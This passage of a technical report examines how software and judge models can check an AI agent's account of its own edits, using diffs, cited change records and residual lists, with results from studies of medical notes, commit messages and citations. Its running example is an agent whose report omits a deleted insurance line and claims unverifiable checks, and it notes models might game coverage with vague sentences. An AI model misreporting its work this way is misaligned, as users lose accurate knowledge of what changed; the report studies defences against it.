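| List the facts, then check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| The same steps in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note, but its only warning is a low score. The longer method identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check the warning in seconds.

In a test on 131 omissions, a judge ranked 57 percent of the pairs correctly without a list of facts, 63 percent with the list but one overall score, and 79 percent when asked for a separate verdict on each fact. Most of the improvement came from the separate verdicts. The small gain from the list alone may also explain why GPT-4 could leave out a fifth of the edits to a paper even though its input contained every edit.

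How the program uses the verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. At the same rate of false alarms, averaging the verdicts caught 7.6 percent of the omissions, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6 percent. Averaging caught fewer because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes the average.

Both methods still missed well over half of the notes with an omission. They did worst when a note had lost its main statement of a fact but repeated the fact elsewhere. The longer method caught none of those 57 cases, and the single prompt caught four.

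Results on real notes were also less clear. Among notes by three commercial scribes, the longer method flagged 51.7 percent of those with a known omission and 22.4 percent of those with no known error. Some flags in the second group may have been correct, because real notes often leave out facts. The researchers sell tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in the result, but they have published their test notes and prompts for others to check.

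### Using the diff as the list

A description of changes should be easier to check than a medical note, because the computed diff already lists the facts. For the budget, the judge would answer separately whether the message mentions the new catering figure, the missing insurance line, the new printing figure and the new total. The answers are yes, no, no and yes, which shows that the message omits the insurance and printing changes.

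An ordinary program could do part of this check. If neither "insurance" nor "310" appears in the message, the program can send that record to the judge first, in case the message mentions the loss in other words.

Results from Chen and colleagues support having a program produce the list. When they asked models to write a few lines of code to pick out the right words, instead of listing the words themselves, the smallest model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.999.

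They also found that a mid-sized model scored 0.76 when it judged each word separately, but only 0.53 when it filled in a form with a checkbox for every word. This is a reason to ask about one record at a time, although this was an older model without extra reasoning, so the difference may be smaller today.

There seems to be no published test of this record-by-record check on agents' messages, and the comparison with medical notes could fail in several ways. The most serious is that a good description should leave out many changes. If an agent changed 200 straight quotation marks to curly ones, the check would report 200 omissions. The medical check had the same problem. When it also flagged missing facts of moderate importance, it caught 59 percent of the notes with an omission but flagged 35.7 percent of the complete ones. A cruder method, which used about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation,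 flagged 98.7 percent of the complete notes. The program therefore needs a way to tell which records matter, which the diff doesn't provide.

False alarms also add up over a long diff. If the judge wrongly reported 1 percent of mentioned changes as missing, it would raise about five false alarms on a description that covered 500 records.

Some answers depend on what counts as a mention. "Updated several figures" arguably covers the printing line, and a strict judge and a lenient one could disagree without either making a mistake. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a standard can matter. A model reviewed 1,295 suspected errors in medical notes twice, with only the instruction changed, and confirmed 9.3 percent under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one. A check on descriptions would need a precise rule, for example that a sentence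 must name the budget line or a group that clearly includes it.

The questions also have the same limits as the diff. If the program matched the wrong rows, the judge will check for the wrong changes, and the questions won't cover consequences that no record contains.

### Checkers for code changes

In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether six open models could judge if a commit message was consistent with its diff, given both. They took real messages from Apache software projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 plant one of seven kinds of mismatch in them. The test has 19,967 mismatched messages and 32,160 correct ones. The table shows the two best models and the average for all six.

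| Message | Kimi K2 | gpt-oss-20B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong file | 91% | 90% | 73% |
| Names the wrong component | 92% | 88% | 69% |
| Adds a change that never happened | 94% | 96% | 66% |
| Gives the wrong action, such as "add" for "remove" | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Leaves out a significant change | 85% | 81% | 64% |
| Names the wrong function | 82% | 83% | 61% |
| Gives the wrong purpose | 67% | 52% | 47% |
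| Correct, but flagged anyway | 17% | 11% | 14% |

The paper's abstract swaps the overall rates for mismatched and correct messages, so the figures here follow the paper's results for each kind of mismatch.

The two best models caught phantom changes more often than omissions, but only by 10 to 15 percentage points, a far smaller gap than in the medical notes. Averaged across the six models, the gap almost disappeared. The small gap is consistent with the idea that a diff gives the judge something to search for, but this isn't a clean test. The typical diff had only 36 lines, and only 176 messages had an omission. Zhang and colleagues also kept a planted mismatch only if Claude could detect it, which probably removed the hardest cases of every kind.

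Models had the most trouble catching descriptions that gave the wrong purpose for a change, because the diff often doesn't show why the change was made. One message said that removing a debugging line would improve monitoring, when the line was actually removed because it could cause a fault. The models missed this error even when given worked examples, surrounding code or instructions to reason step by step.

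When Kimi K2 reasoned step by step, it detected 90 percent of omissions, up from 85, and 82 percent of wrong purposes, up from 67. But it also flagged 22 percent of the correct messages, up from 17, and its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use than in this test, where 38 percent of the messages were wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 descriptions are wrong, which is close to the higher estimate for agents' pull requests. Without step-by-step reasoning, Kimi K2 would catch about 43 of them but also flag about 165 correct ones, so about four out of five warnings would be false. A false warning would waste less of the user's time if it named the record or sentence in question.

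### Claims that the diff doesn't support

A judge can also start from the description and look for evidence of each claim in the diff. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this with comments by an AI code reviewer at the software company Atlassian. In one example, the reviewer warned that an edit exposed a database to attack, although the edit didn't touch any database code. Under the paper's definition, a single unsupported claim makes the whole comment a hallucination.

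Human annotators found 32 such comments among 143. The best judge, Gemini 3 with instructions to argue both for and against each comment, had an F1 score of 0.85. The same model scored 0.82 with a plain request, which cost less than a cent per comment. With only 32 bad comments, a few different verdicts could change the ranking.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues then compared the judges' verdicts with 557 reactions from Atlassian's developers, and the results were weaker. Developers gave a thumbs-up to 66 percent of all the comments and to 67 to 72 percent of those a judge accepted, depending on the judge, so filtering would have made little difference. Every judge would also have removed at least a third of the comments that developers liked. However, a useful review comment may draw on knowledge from outside the diff, while the diff should always support a statement about what changed.

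Models can be good at checking statements against a record. Fox and colleagues cite a test on hospital summaries in which an AI checker, given the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2 percent of the statements. For the budget, such a checker would find support for the claims about catering and the total, but none for the claim that the agent checked the other lines. It would miss the lost insurance line because the message doesn't mention it.

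Checking only for missing records can overlook false claims. The longer method for medical notes correctly ranked 66 percent of the pairs with an added or altered fact, worse than all eight simple judges, because an invented fact doesn't remove any real ones. A thorough reviewer would therefore have to check every important record against the description and every claim in the description against the diff.

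## How can each sentence be tied to the change it describes?

To check a finished description, a judge has to work out which change each sentence is about, and can get that wrong. This is easier if the model cites the change records as it writes. If the sentence about catering comes with the identifier c1, a program can look up record c1 and compare it with the sentence. This link from a sentence to a record is called an *anchor*.

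Annotators for Ruan and colleagues summarized the revisions to 42 papers in 784 sentences and linked those sentences by hand to the edits they described, making 1,364 links. Nobody will do that for every message from an agent, so a model has to supply the links and a program has to check them.

### The method, step by step

1. The program saves the before state when the agent starts and the after state when it finishes.
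2. It computes the diff between them.
3. It gives every change record an identifier.
4. A language model receives the records and writes the description. With each sentence, it lists the identifiers of the records that the sentence describes. It writes placeholders instead of names and numbers.
5. The program rejects any identifier that isn't in the diff and asks the model to try again.
6. It replaces the placeholders with values from the records.
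7. It checks whether the cited records make each sentence true, by calculation where possible and otherwise with a second model.
8. It works out which records no sentence cites.
9. It shows the description, with a link from each sentence to its records, and lists the uncited records underneath. This is the *residual list*.

Only steps 4 and 7 need a language model. In step 4, the model might write `{c1.name} went up from {c1.old} to {c1.new}` and cite c1. The program turns this into "Catering went up from 1,850 to 2,050".

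If the model keeps citing c9, which doesn't exist, or keeps writing a sentence that fails the check, the program can delete the sentence. No change is lost, because any record that only this sentence cited moves to the residual list. Even if the model produces nothing usable, the user still gets the whole diff.

Developers can already build much of this with existing tools. According to *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for a Claude feature, a developer can divide the source material into blocks, and Claude cites those blocks by number. Each change record could be one block. According to the same documentation, a citation isn't guaranteed for every value when a developer asks for a list of values, so a program would still have to check for missing citations.

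### Coverage and support

Let D be the set of change records and A(s) the set of records that sentence s cites. For a description with n sentences,

coverage = |A(s₁) ∪ A(s₂) ∪ … ∪ A(sₙ)| / |D|

This is the number of records the description cites, counting each record once, divided by the number of records in the diff. If A(s) is empty, sentence *s* is *unanchored*.

Here is the agent's message about the event budget, divided into sentences and with anchors added.

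| Sentence | Records cited | Do the records make it true? |
|---|---|---|
| I updated catering. | c1 | yes |
| I recalculated the total. | c4 | yes |
| I checked the other lines. | none | the diff can't settle it |

The message cites two of the four records, so its coverage is 50 percent. The residual list contains the other two, "Insurance: 310, removed" and "Printing: 220 → 200", so the user learns that the insurance line was removed even though the agent never mentioned it.

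The program could also send c2 and c3 back to the model and ask for the missing sentences. A repaired description might look like this:

| Sentence | Records cited |
|---|---|
| Catering went up from 1,850 to 2,050. | c1 |
| The insurance line, which was 310, is gone. | c2 |
| Printing went down from 220 to 200. | c3 |
| The total is now 4,650 instead of 4,780. | c4 |

Coverage is now 4/4, and the residual list is empty. The claim about checking the other lines is gone because no record could support it. A developer might prefer to keep such sentences and label them unconfirmed.

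Anchors also help expose phantom changes. If the agent never added a contingency line, the diff has no record of one, so a sentence claiming it did must have no anchor, cite an identifier that doesn't exist, or cite a record of something else. A program can detect the first two cases without understanding the sentence, but detecting the third requires checking whether the cited record supports the sentence. If the diff is empty, calculating coverage would mean dividing by zero, so the program should report that it found no changes.

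A description can have high coverage but contain false sentences, or be accurate but leave out most of the changes. Most measures of citation quality assess only the sentences that were written. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two common ones. *Citation precision* is the share of cited passages that are relevant to the sentence. *Citation recall* is 1 if the cited passages together fully support the sentence, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A description that accurately mentioned one change out of a hundred could score perfectly on both. That is usually fine for answering a question, where most of the source material is irrelevant, but someone who wants to know what an agent changed also needs to know about the other 99 changes.

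### How much to put in a record

Wang and colleagues used these measures to study the size of the passages that models cite. They cut long documents into units of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models answer questions with citations. The best size was usually four to eight sentences. Using the best size instead of single sentences raised the citation scores by 2 to 97 percent (median 40 percent) but hardly changed the correctness of the answers. The researchers think a single sentence often lacks context, such as the name of the person it is about.

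These numbers don't transfer directly, because a diff isn't a long document and another model did the scoring. But a record that reads "D4: 220 → 200" has the same weakness, because neither a model nor a user can tell what it concerns. "Printing, amount: 220 → 200" is better. A record can also be too large. If the whole budget table were one record, almost any sentence about the budget could cite it, and the user would learn very little from the link.

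Research on citations is only a partial guide here, because a change record is closer to a single fact than to the sources usually cited. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that work on grounded text generation mostly cites whole documents or paragraphs.

### Letting a program fill in the values

Programs filled in templates long before language models existed. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had a language model write the template. Their method, SymGen, gives the model data in which every value has a field name. The model writes ordinary prose but puts a field name in double curly brackets wherever a value belongs. A program then inserts the values, and a reader can point at a number to see where it came from.

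The researchers tested whether the references pointed to the right fields in reports of 20 basketball games. Each report drew on a large table of statistics. The references were right 99.77 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52 percent with GPT-4. A simple program that searched the text for each value in the table and linked every match was right only 35.40 and 46.10 percent of the time.

Searching works badly because the same value can appear more than once in a table. A 12 in a basketball report might be one player's points or another player's rebounds. If a budget had 200 for printing and 200 for flowers, a search for "200" couldn't tell which line a sentence was about. A reference that the model writes along with the sentence can record which value it describes, and that information is hard to recover later.

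Some references failed. If a model named a field that didn't exist, the reader saw the word "undefined", and a mistake in the bracket notation could make the whole text fail. In tests on biographies and basketball reports, up to 4 percent of texts had at least one failed reference, depending on the model and the instructions, and up to 2 percent failed completely. The tests used models from 2023, and a program can catch both kinds of failure before the user sees them.

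Including the references reduced the quality of the text only slightly. When the models were given a couple of examples, their biographies matched the test's reference texts about as closely as those they wrote without the references. Their basketball reports matched slightly less closely.

SymGen can also do calculations. In one report, the model added two quarter scores to get the half-time score. For the budget, the model could write `{c4.old - c4.new}`, and the program would calculate that the total fell by 130. On a set of problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 got 75 percent right with this kind of notation and 64 percent when it did the arithmetic in its own text.

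Readers sometimes prefer a rounded number, which they can't get if the program always inserts the exact one. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes letting the model write the number and attach an identifier for the stored value. The software that displays the text then compares the number with that value under a chosen rule. The rule for a drug dose might require an exact match, while other rules might allow rounding, or a small difference if the text includes a word such as "about". If that last rule allowed a difference of 5 percent, "about 2,000" would pass for the new catering figure of 2,050, but a plain "2,000" would not.

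Numbers that pass get a mark, those that fail get a warning, and those without an identifier get neither. The display software adds the mark, so a model can't obtain one by writing "verified" next to a number. Solatorio cautions that users may think the mark guarantees the whole sentence when it covers only the number. A program that looks for numbers would miss claims about quantity that contain no digits, such as "Catering nearly doubled."

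### Anchoring during or after writing

A model may do better if it chooses the records a sentence will describe before writing it. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o plan each sentence of an answer by choosing which source sentences to use and whether to paraphrase, shorten or merge them. A model then carried out each step, and the chosen source sentences automatically became the citations. For the budget, a plan might merge c2 and c3 into one sentence about costs that went down, and the model would write that sentence from those two records.

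When GPT-4o wrote and cited at the same time, it left 16 to 36 percent of its sentences without a citation, depending on the task. With planning, every sentence had one, and citation scores rose from about 55 out of 100 to between 79 and 90. Automatic scores for the answers' content fell by about one point on two tasks and nearly eight on the third, although people who compared the answers saw a smaller drop.

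Wan and colleagues also tried adding citations to finished answers. A model simply asked to do this scored 7.8 out of 100, and their planning method scored 47.4. An agent's existing message would also need citations added afterward, because the agent wrote it without identifiers. The budget has only four records to choose from, so the results should be far better than with long documents. Still, it seems safer to have a model write a new description from the diff than to add anchors to the old message.

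Software can also restrict what a model can write through *constrained decoding*, which blocks any next word that would break a rule. This could prevent the model from writing an unknown identifier. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) used it to force two small models to quote their sources word for word. The quotations were genuine but often the wrong ones, with scores for quoting the right passage ranging from 17 to 55 out of 100. Similarly, a model that can write only c1, c2, c3 or c4 can still pick the wrong one.

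The models also cited earlier documents more often. On medical questions with an average of five source documents, 81.8 percent of citations went to the first two. A model describing a diff of 300 records might likewise cover the early ones and omit the rest. The omitted records would then appear in the residual list, so the user could at least see what had happened.

Matching can also start from the changes and link each one to a sentence. *SWE-Chain* (2026), a test of coding agents on software upgrades, gives a model a diff and a release note that lists the tasks in an upgrade. The model must assign every block of changed lines to at least one task, to "doc" for changes to comments and documentation, or to "others". A program can easily check that no block was left out. For the budget, "others" would work as the residual list. However, a model that must place every record may misplace some,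 for example by filing the lost insurance line under catering.

### Which sentences can the diff settle?

Some sentences are easy to check against the records they cite, and others contain claims that no diff could confirm.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A single value | Printing went down from 220 to 200. | the change record |
| A total or pattern | All prices rose 5%. | the change records and the full before state |
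| Nothing else changed | The other lines are the same. | the whole diff |
| An effect | The event now costs less than the grant. | the diff and other data, if the data exist |
| A reason | The printer sent a lower quote. | something outside the diff |

A program can check a single value completely. If the program fills in the numbers itself, they are guaranteed to be correct. It can also choose between "went up" and "went down" by comparing the old and new values, so the model doesn't have to work out the direction.

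A sentence that describes a pattern can be hard to check from the diff alone. Suppose an agent raises the prices on a menu and the description reads "All prices rose 5%". For each change record, the program can multiply the old price by 1.05, round to the nearest cent and compare the result with the new price. The rounding matters because a price of 4.99 should become 5.24, which is a rise of slightly more than 5 percent, and a program that required exactly 5 percent would wrongly report an error. But a price that the agent forgot to raise has no change record, so a program that looked only at the diff would accept the sentence. The program also has to count the prices in the before state and confirm that each one has a record.

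The sentence "Nothing else changed" has no change to cite, so it is unanchored under the definition above, but a program can easily check it by looking for records that no other sentence cites. In the agent's original message about the budget, no sentence cites c2 or c3, so the claim would be false. It is probably best to forbid the model from writing this sentence and have the program add it when every record has been cited. The program should also name what it compared, as in "No other amounts in this table changed", because the diff may not include comments, formatting or emails that the agent sent.

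A program can check only some statements about a change's effects. If the spreadsheet includes a grant of 4,700, the program can confirm that the new total of 4,650 is below it and the old one was above it. The sentence "The event is no longer insured" cites the right record but goes beyond it. The diff shows that a line disappeared from the budget, but the insurance policy may still exist, or nobody may have bought one yet.

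The diff can't confirm why the agent made a change, but a model could link the reason it gives to a source the user can open, such as the user's request or the email with the printer's quote.

### Misleading sentences with correct links

In an earlier version of *Citations*, Anthropic promised that citations would "contain valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer leads to a real passage, but that passage may not support the sentence. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that in SymGen, too, the words around a correct value can be false. If a model writes `{c3.name} rose to {c3.new}` when the value fell to 200, the program will still produce "Printing rose to 200", with the correct number and a working link.

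*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries of medical trials reverse the direction of a result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. In one method, a model chose values for a fixed template and a program wrote them out. Reviewers read 120 of these summaries without knowing which method had produced them. Of those that gave a clear direction, 14.3 percent reversed it, compared with 12.0 percent when a model wrote freely. So the template did not reduce these errors when a model chose the values.

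In Fan and colleagues' own method, *claim-locked reporting*, a program decides which findings the report will include, the numbers and direction of each, and how strongly the text may state it, all before the model writes anything. A program also writes out the numbers and directions, and the model adds only the connecting prose. None of the 120 summaries produced this way reversed a direction. Very few reversals were to be expected, because the method received the correct direction as part of its data and the reviewers belonged to the research team. A diff program can also supply the correct direction, since it can always compute which of two numbers is larger.

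Automatic scoring can miss these reversals. Fan and colleagues describe a summary that used the right numbers from a trial but reversed its result. It scored a perfect 1.00 on FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy. In another case, their own method correctly reported a rise from 2.77 to 5.76 and scored 0. A check on change descriptions should therefore compare the direction of the change instead of relying on matching wording.

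A true sentence can also mislead. In a brain-scan study that Fan and colleagues used, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight people. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index, which they had used to form the two groups, only 8 differences remained. A reader who saw only the first number could think obesity had an effect beyond that of body mass index. Claim-locked reporting puts both numbers in one claim, so the report can't include one without the other.

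The budget has a similar problem. "The total is down by 130" is true and cites c4, but a user may be pleased by it without realizing that the total fell only because the insurance line is gone. A program could require any sentence about the total to include the changes behind it: catering added 200, removing insurance subtracted 310, and printing subtracted 20. Whenever a formula connects the total to the other lines, the program can follow it to find these changes.

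Slanted wording is harder to prevent. "Tidied up the insurance line" could cite c2, and a lenient judge might accept it. The program could supply the verb as well as the value, so that any sentence about a removed record has to include "removed". The text will be less varied, but few users will mind.

Anchors also inherit any mistakes in the diff. If the program matched the wrong rows, a false sentence could cite a real record that supports it.

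### When one sentence cites everything

Suppose the model writes "Updated several figures in the budget" and cites c1, c2, c3 and c4. Coverage is 4/4 and the residual list is empty, but the user learns less than they would have without the sentence, because the program would then have listed all four changes. In a diff of forty records, one such sentence could hide forty changes. A model trained for high coverage might well learn to write sentences like this.

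The simplest remedy is to count a record as covered only if it is cited in a sentence that cites no more than, say, three records. The vague sentence about the budget would then cover nothing, and all four records would return to the residual list. In the summaries for Ruan and colleagues, people averaged 1.74 links per sentence, so a cap of three would probably not affect most ordinary sentences.

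A cap on the number of changes per sentence causes trouble when many changes are alike. If an agent replaces a supplier's old name in forty places, the user doesn't need fourteen sentences about it. The program can lift the cap for groups it has checked itself. If all forty records have the same old and new text, they can count as one change, and the program can fill in the number: "Replaced the supplier's name in 40 places." The user should still be able to open the full list from that sentence and look for exceptions.

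A model can also stay under the cap and still write vague sentences, such as "Adjusted two of the costs. Adjusted two other figures." To prevent this, the program can require each sentence to name every record it cites, or to name a group that the program has checked. This is easy to enforce because the name comes from a placeholder such as `{c2.name}`. A sentence that cites c2 without naming the insurance line would fail.

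These rules make the description more specific but also longer. When the diff is long, the description has to cover less of it, and somebody has to decide what goes into the residual list.

### Simpler designs

Anchored prose takes some work to build, and a simpler design is sometimes good enough.

| Design | Does every change appear? | Can the wording mislead? | With 500 changes, the user has to |
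|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | yes | rarely | read 500 short sentences |
| Diff with headings | yes | rarely | find the right heading |
| Prose with a link to the whole diff | only in the diff | yes | search the diff for each claim |
| Anchored prose with a residual list | yes, in a sentence or the list | yes, but less often | read the prose and look through the list |

With fixed templates, a program writes every sentence without a model. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that careful templates can rule out invented facts, but they take a lot of manual work, suit only one kind of data and can sound robotic. Templates take less work for a diff than for a basketball report because change records come in only three types. A sentence like "Insurance removed (was 310)" is clear, though not elegant. For a budget with four changes, templates are probably the best design.

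Excel's pane of recent edits also uses a regular form, and Microsoft says a user can shorten the list by selecting a sheet, a range or a cell.

If a model chooses what goes into a template to keep it short, the template no longer guarantees completeness. When Fan and colleagues did this with the brain-scan data, two reports from the same results shared only 61.1 percent of their numbers on average, compared with 98.5 percent for claim-locked reporting. A user who ran the same summary twice could read about different changes each time. A repeatable summary can still be inaccurate, since a program can leave out the same line every time.

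A diff with headings keeps every record and groups the records by place, such as "Budget" and "Guest list". A more visual diff marks the changes in the document itself. Tiptap's *Review changes (as a summary)*, a guide for developers who build text editors, shows how to compare a document before and after an agent's work, with inserted text in green and deleted text in red. Each change has an identifier, so the user can accept or reject it separately. Anchored prose could offer the same choice. For example, the sentence about the insurance line could have a button next to it that restores the line.

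Prose with a link to the whole diff is the easiest design to add to an existing agent. But a user who doubts the sentence about printing has to find the right entry in the diff, and anyone who trusts the prose may never open the diff and see that insurance is missing.

GitHub is a site where programmers store and review code. GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot assistant describes how a model summarizes a pull request from the diff, with a short overview and a list of key changes. Each item in the list links to the lines of code it describes, so the links are anchors. But the summary skips any file with more than 400 added and deleted lines, so it may leave out the largest changes. A residual list would at least name the skipped files. The summary also doesn't update when someone changes the code afterwards. A description should record which two versions it compares, so that the software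 can warn the user when it is out of date.

Anthropic says that in its Excel add-in, Claude highlights every cell it updates and adds comments, and that its answers about a workbook link to the cells they mention. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* still advises people to review all changes before they finalize their work. A comment on a cell is a convenient way to explain a changed value, such as the new printing figure. It works less well for the insurance line, because a deleted row leaves no cell to highlight or click. A link to the change record would still work, since the record keeps the old name and amount.

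## Who decides which changes are worth mentioning?

If an agent has made 500 changes, a readable description has to leave most of them out, and the list of unmentioned changes beneath it will have hundreds of entries. Leaving out a change can therefore be reasonable, but somebody or something has to decide which ones to leave out. A developer can write rules in advance, a language model can judge each case, or software can compare each change with what the user asked for.

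### Size is a poor guide

A small edit can matter more than a large one, so a description that lists the biggest changes first can leave an important one until last, even though a program can easily measure how much text changed. Suppose an agent reformats ten pages of a lease and also changes "The tenant shall insure the premises" to "The tenant may insure the premises". The second edit changes only one word, but it makes the insurance optional. Similarly, one extra digit in a prescription turns 5 mg into 50 mg.

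Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, lets people suggest edits to other users' posts. According to *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026), about one in six suggestions is rejected. Rejected edits tended to be only slightly larger than accepted ones. The best predictor of rejection was how many of the editor's earlier suggestions had been accepted. Rejection is only a rough stand-in for importance, since a reviewer may reject an edit for being trivial.

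In the event budget, ranking the changes by amount happens to work, because insurance comes first at 310, ahead of catering at 200. If the insurance had cost 15, it would have come last, even though the user would need to hear about it just as much.

### Fixed rules

A developer can set rules that require a description to mention every deletion and every change to an amount, a date or a name. For contracts, the rules could also cover words such as "shall", "may", "not" and "unless". A program can apply these rules directly to the change records. It gives the same result every time, and a user who wonders why a change is missing can look at the rules.

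The rule about deletions picks out the insurance line, but the rule about amounts picks out all four changes, so it doesn't shorten the list. Most spreadsheet changes involve amounts. A developer could set a threshold, but it could miss small changes that matter, such as a tax rate going from 20 to 21 percent, which is an increase of only a twentieth.

Rules also don't account for context, so a rule about deletions applies equally to an empty row, a duplicate guest and the insurance line. They are still a good minimum, because they guarantee that a description includes certain kinds of change even when a model would rate them unimportant.

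### A model's judgment

A model can take context into account. For example, it may correctly classify an event without insurance as a risk and an empty row as harmless. But different models often give different answers about what matters.

The study of medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, which tested whether models notice omissions, also tested how consistently they grade importance. Two successive models from the same family graded 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, without written criteria. They gave the same grade 66 percent of the time, which sounds respectable until you allow for luck. The usual way to do that is *Cohen's kappa*:

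kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people review the same 100 changes and each calls 80 important. If each picked those 80 at random, both would call about 64 changes important and about 4 unimportant, so they would agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

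For the two models, kappa was only 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59 percent agreement. Much of the disagreement ran in one direction. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical, so one model may simply have been stricter. Two models that differ this way could still rank changes similarly, but they would draw the line between "mention" and "leave out" in different places.

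The researchers then wrote a *rubric*, a set of definitions and examples with tests for the grader to apply in order. An error in a note is critical if it would plausibly lead a competent doctor to act differently, or if it removes a safeguard. It is supporting if it only makes the note a worse record, and peripheral otherwise. Two models from different families graded 683 details with this rubric, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.662.

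The improvement can't all be attributed to the rubric, because the pair of graders and the items also changed. A version closer to the first test's design gave a kappa of 0.50 to 0.56 with the rubric, so easier items probably explain only part of the improvement. Two clinicians also applied the rubric to separate sets of findings, 32 in all. Their grades matched the existing ones on 25 findings and were within one grade on the other seven.

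A similar rubric could work for an agent's changes. Losing the insurance line might not change what the user does today, but it could mean nobody buys cover, so it would count as critical under the test about safeguards. The cut to printing would probably be supporting, and a switch from straight to curly quotation marks would be peripheral.

But a rubric won't necessarily make a description short. On one set of 472 details, a model graded 64 percent as critical with the rubric, while an earlier model from the same family graded 51 percent as critical without it. Under the medical rubric, graders who can't decide between two grades must choose the lower one. For a description of changes, the higher grade is probably safer, since an unnecessary sentence takes only a few seconds to read.

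Agreement between models doesn't show that they are right. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments of which attributes were relevant for personalization. Models agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.597) more than people agreed with one another (0.426), and agreement between models and people was lower still (0.300). Each person marked about 20 percent of the attributes as relevant, while models marked 40 to 60 percent. A second model asked to confirm a selection may therefore just repeat the first model's preferences.

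*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar mismatch in older models. The researchers had 13 models summarize texts in 10 to 200 words and tracked what dropped out as the limit got tighter. The models were extremely consistent from one run to the next, but what they kept had an average correlation of only 0.24 with experts' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. For medical trials, three physicians all gave the statistical results the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5.

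The experts didn't always agree. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for discussions in astrophysics papers, so for some kinds of text there may be no single correct ranking for a model to learn.

Newer models still disagree when the question is vague. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, without extra reasoning time, to pick the most important parts of a document. The overlap between their choices (F1) was 0.46, or 0.64 if the prompt included an example. When the models instead had to identify which parts of the document a given summary drew on, the overlap was 0.72, or 0.77 with an example.

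Ai and colleagues use this to score a point's importance by counting how many of five summaries include it. A developer could adapt the method by having a model write five descriptions of the same diff and ranking each change by how many descriptions mention it. This ranking should vary less than one based on a single model response. But if the model tends to leave out changes that seem unrelated to the request, all five descriptions could omit the insurance change, giving it a score of zero.

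### Comparing the changes with the request

The user's request records what they expect to find changed, so it can also help decide what to mention. In *LOGIC*, Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) used invented electrical designs for aircraft to test how well software can match changes to requests. An engineer might ask for a connector pin to be reassigned, but the next version of the design may also contain a thicker wire and a replaced component. Anyone who wants to know the consequences of the request must first pick out the changes that belong to it.

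A program computes the diff. A model receives the list of changes and the request, and either returns the identifiers of the changes the request covers or declines to choose. As with anchors, the program rejects any identifier that isn't in the diff. A program then traces the effects of the selected changes through the connected parts of the design.

The test had 168 cases. In 144, the request matched at least one change, and in the other 24 the correct response was to decline. Shoaib and colleagues compared three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a matching rule that uses no model. The rule selects a change if the request contains a complete name or other text value that appears in that change's record and in no other.

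On 96 requests that contained recognizable names or values, the matching rule scored an F1 of 1.00, and the models scored 0.66 to 0.78. On 12 requests that identified something only by its relation to other parts, the rule scored 0.00 and the models 0.50 to 0.64. A comparable request for the budget would be "use the caterer's new quote for the line below Venue", which doesn't contain the word "Catering". On another 12 requests, which paraphrased a part by describing its function, the rule scored 0.76, higher than any of the models.

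The models also did much worse on longer lists. The table shows F1 scores for the 96 requests with recognizable names or values, and then for 48 harder ones, most of them paraphrased.

| Requests | Changes in the list | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizable names or values | 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | 16 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| | 64 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
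| Harder | 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| | 16 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| | 64 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Even these small models did well with four changes, the number in the budget. This suggests giving a model a few records at a time instead of the whole diff, although Shoaib and colleagues didn't test that. The size of the whole design mattered far less. The program's accuracy hardly changed when it traced the same selections through designs with about 1,000 to 100,000 parts, so the main difficulty was selecting the right changes.

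The models often answered when they should have declined. Of the 24 requests with no safe answer, Qwen declined 10, and Llama and Mistral declined none. A check based on the matching rule was then added, so that the software declined if no change the model selected had a literal match in the request. With this check, each model had 16 correct refusals and only four unsafe answers. However, the share of requests answered, among those that did have an answer, fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

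All four of the remaining unsafe answers came from the six requests that contradicted themselves. A similar request for the budget would be "set Catering, the 220 line, to 2,050", where the name refers to catering but 220 is the amount for printing. Both the name and the amount have a literal match in the budget, which the check counts as evidence, so it lets the answer through.

These results are only a limited guide to current systems. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes them far weaker than today's best, and each ran only once per case. The 96 requests suited the matching rule by design, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would handle requests as people really write them. Shoaib and colleagues also added the harder cases after seeing where matching failed.

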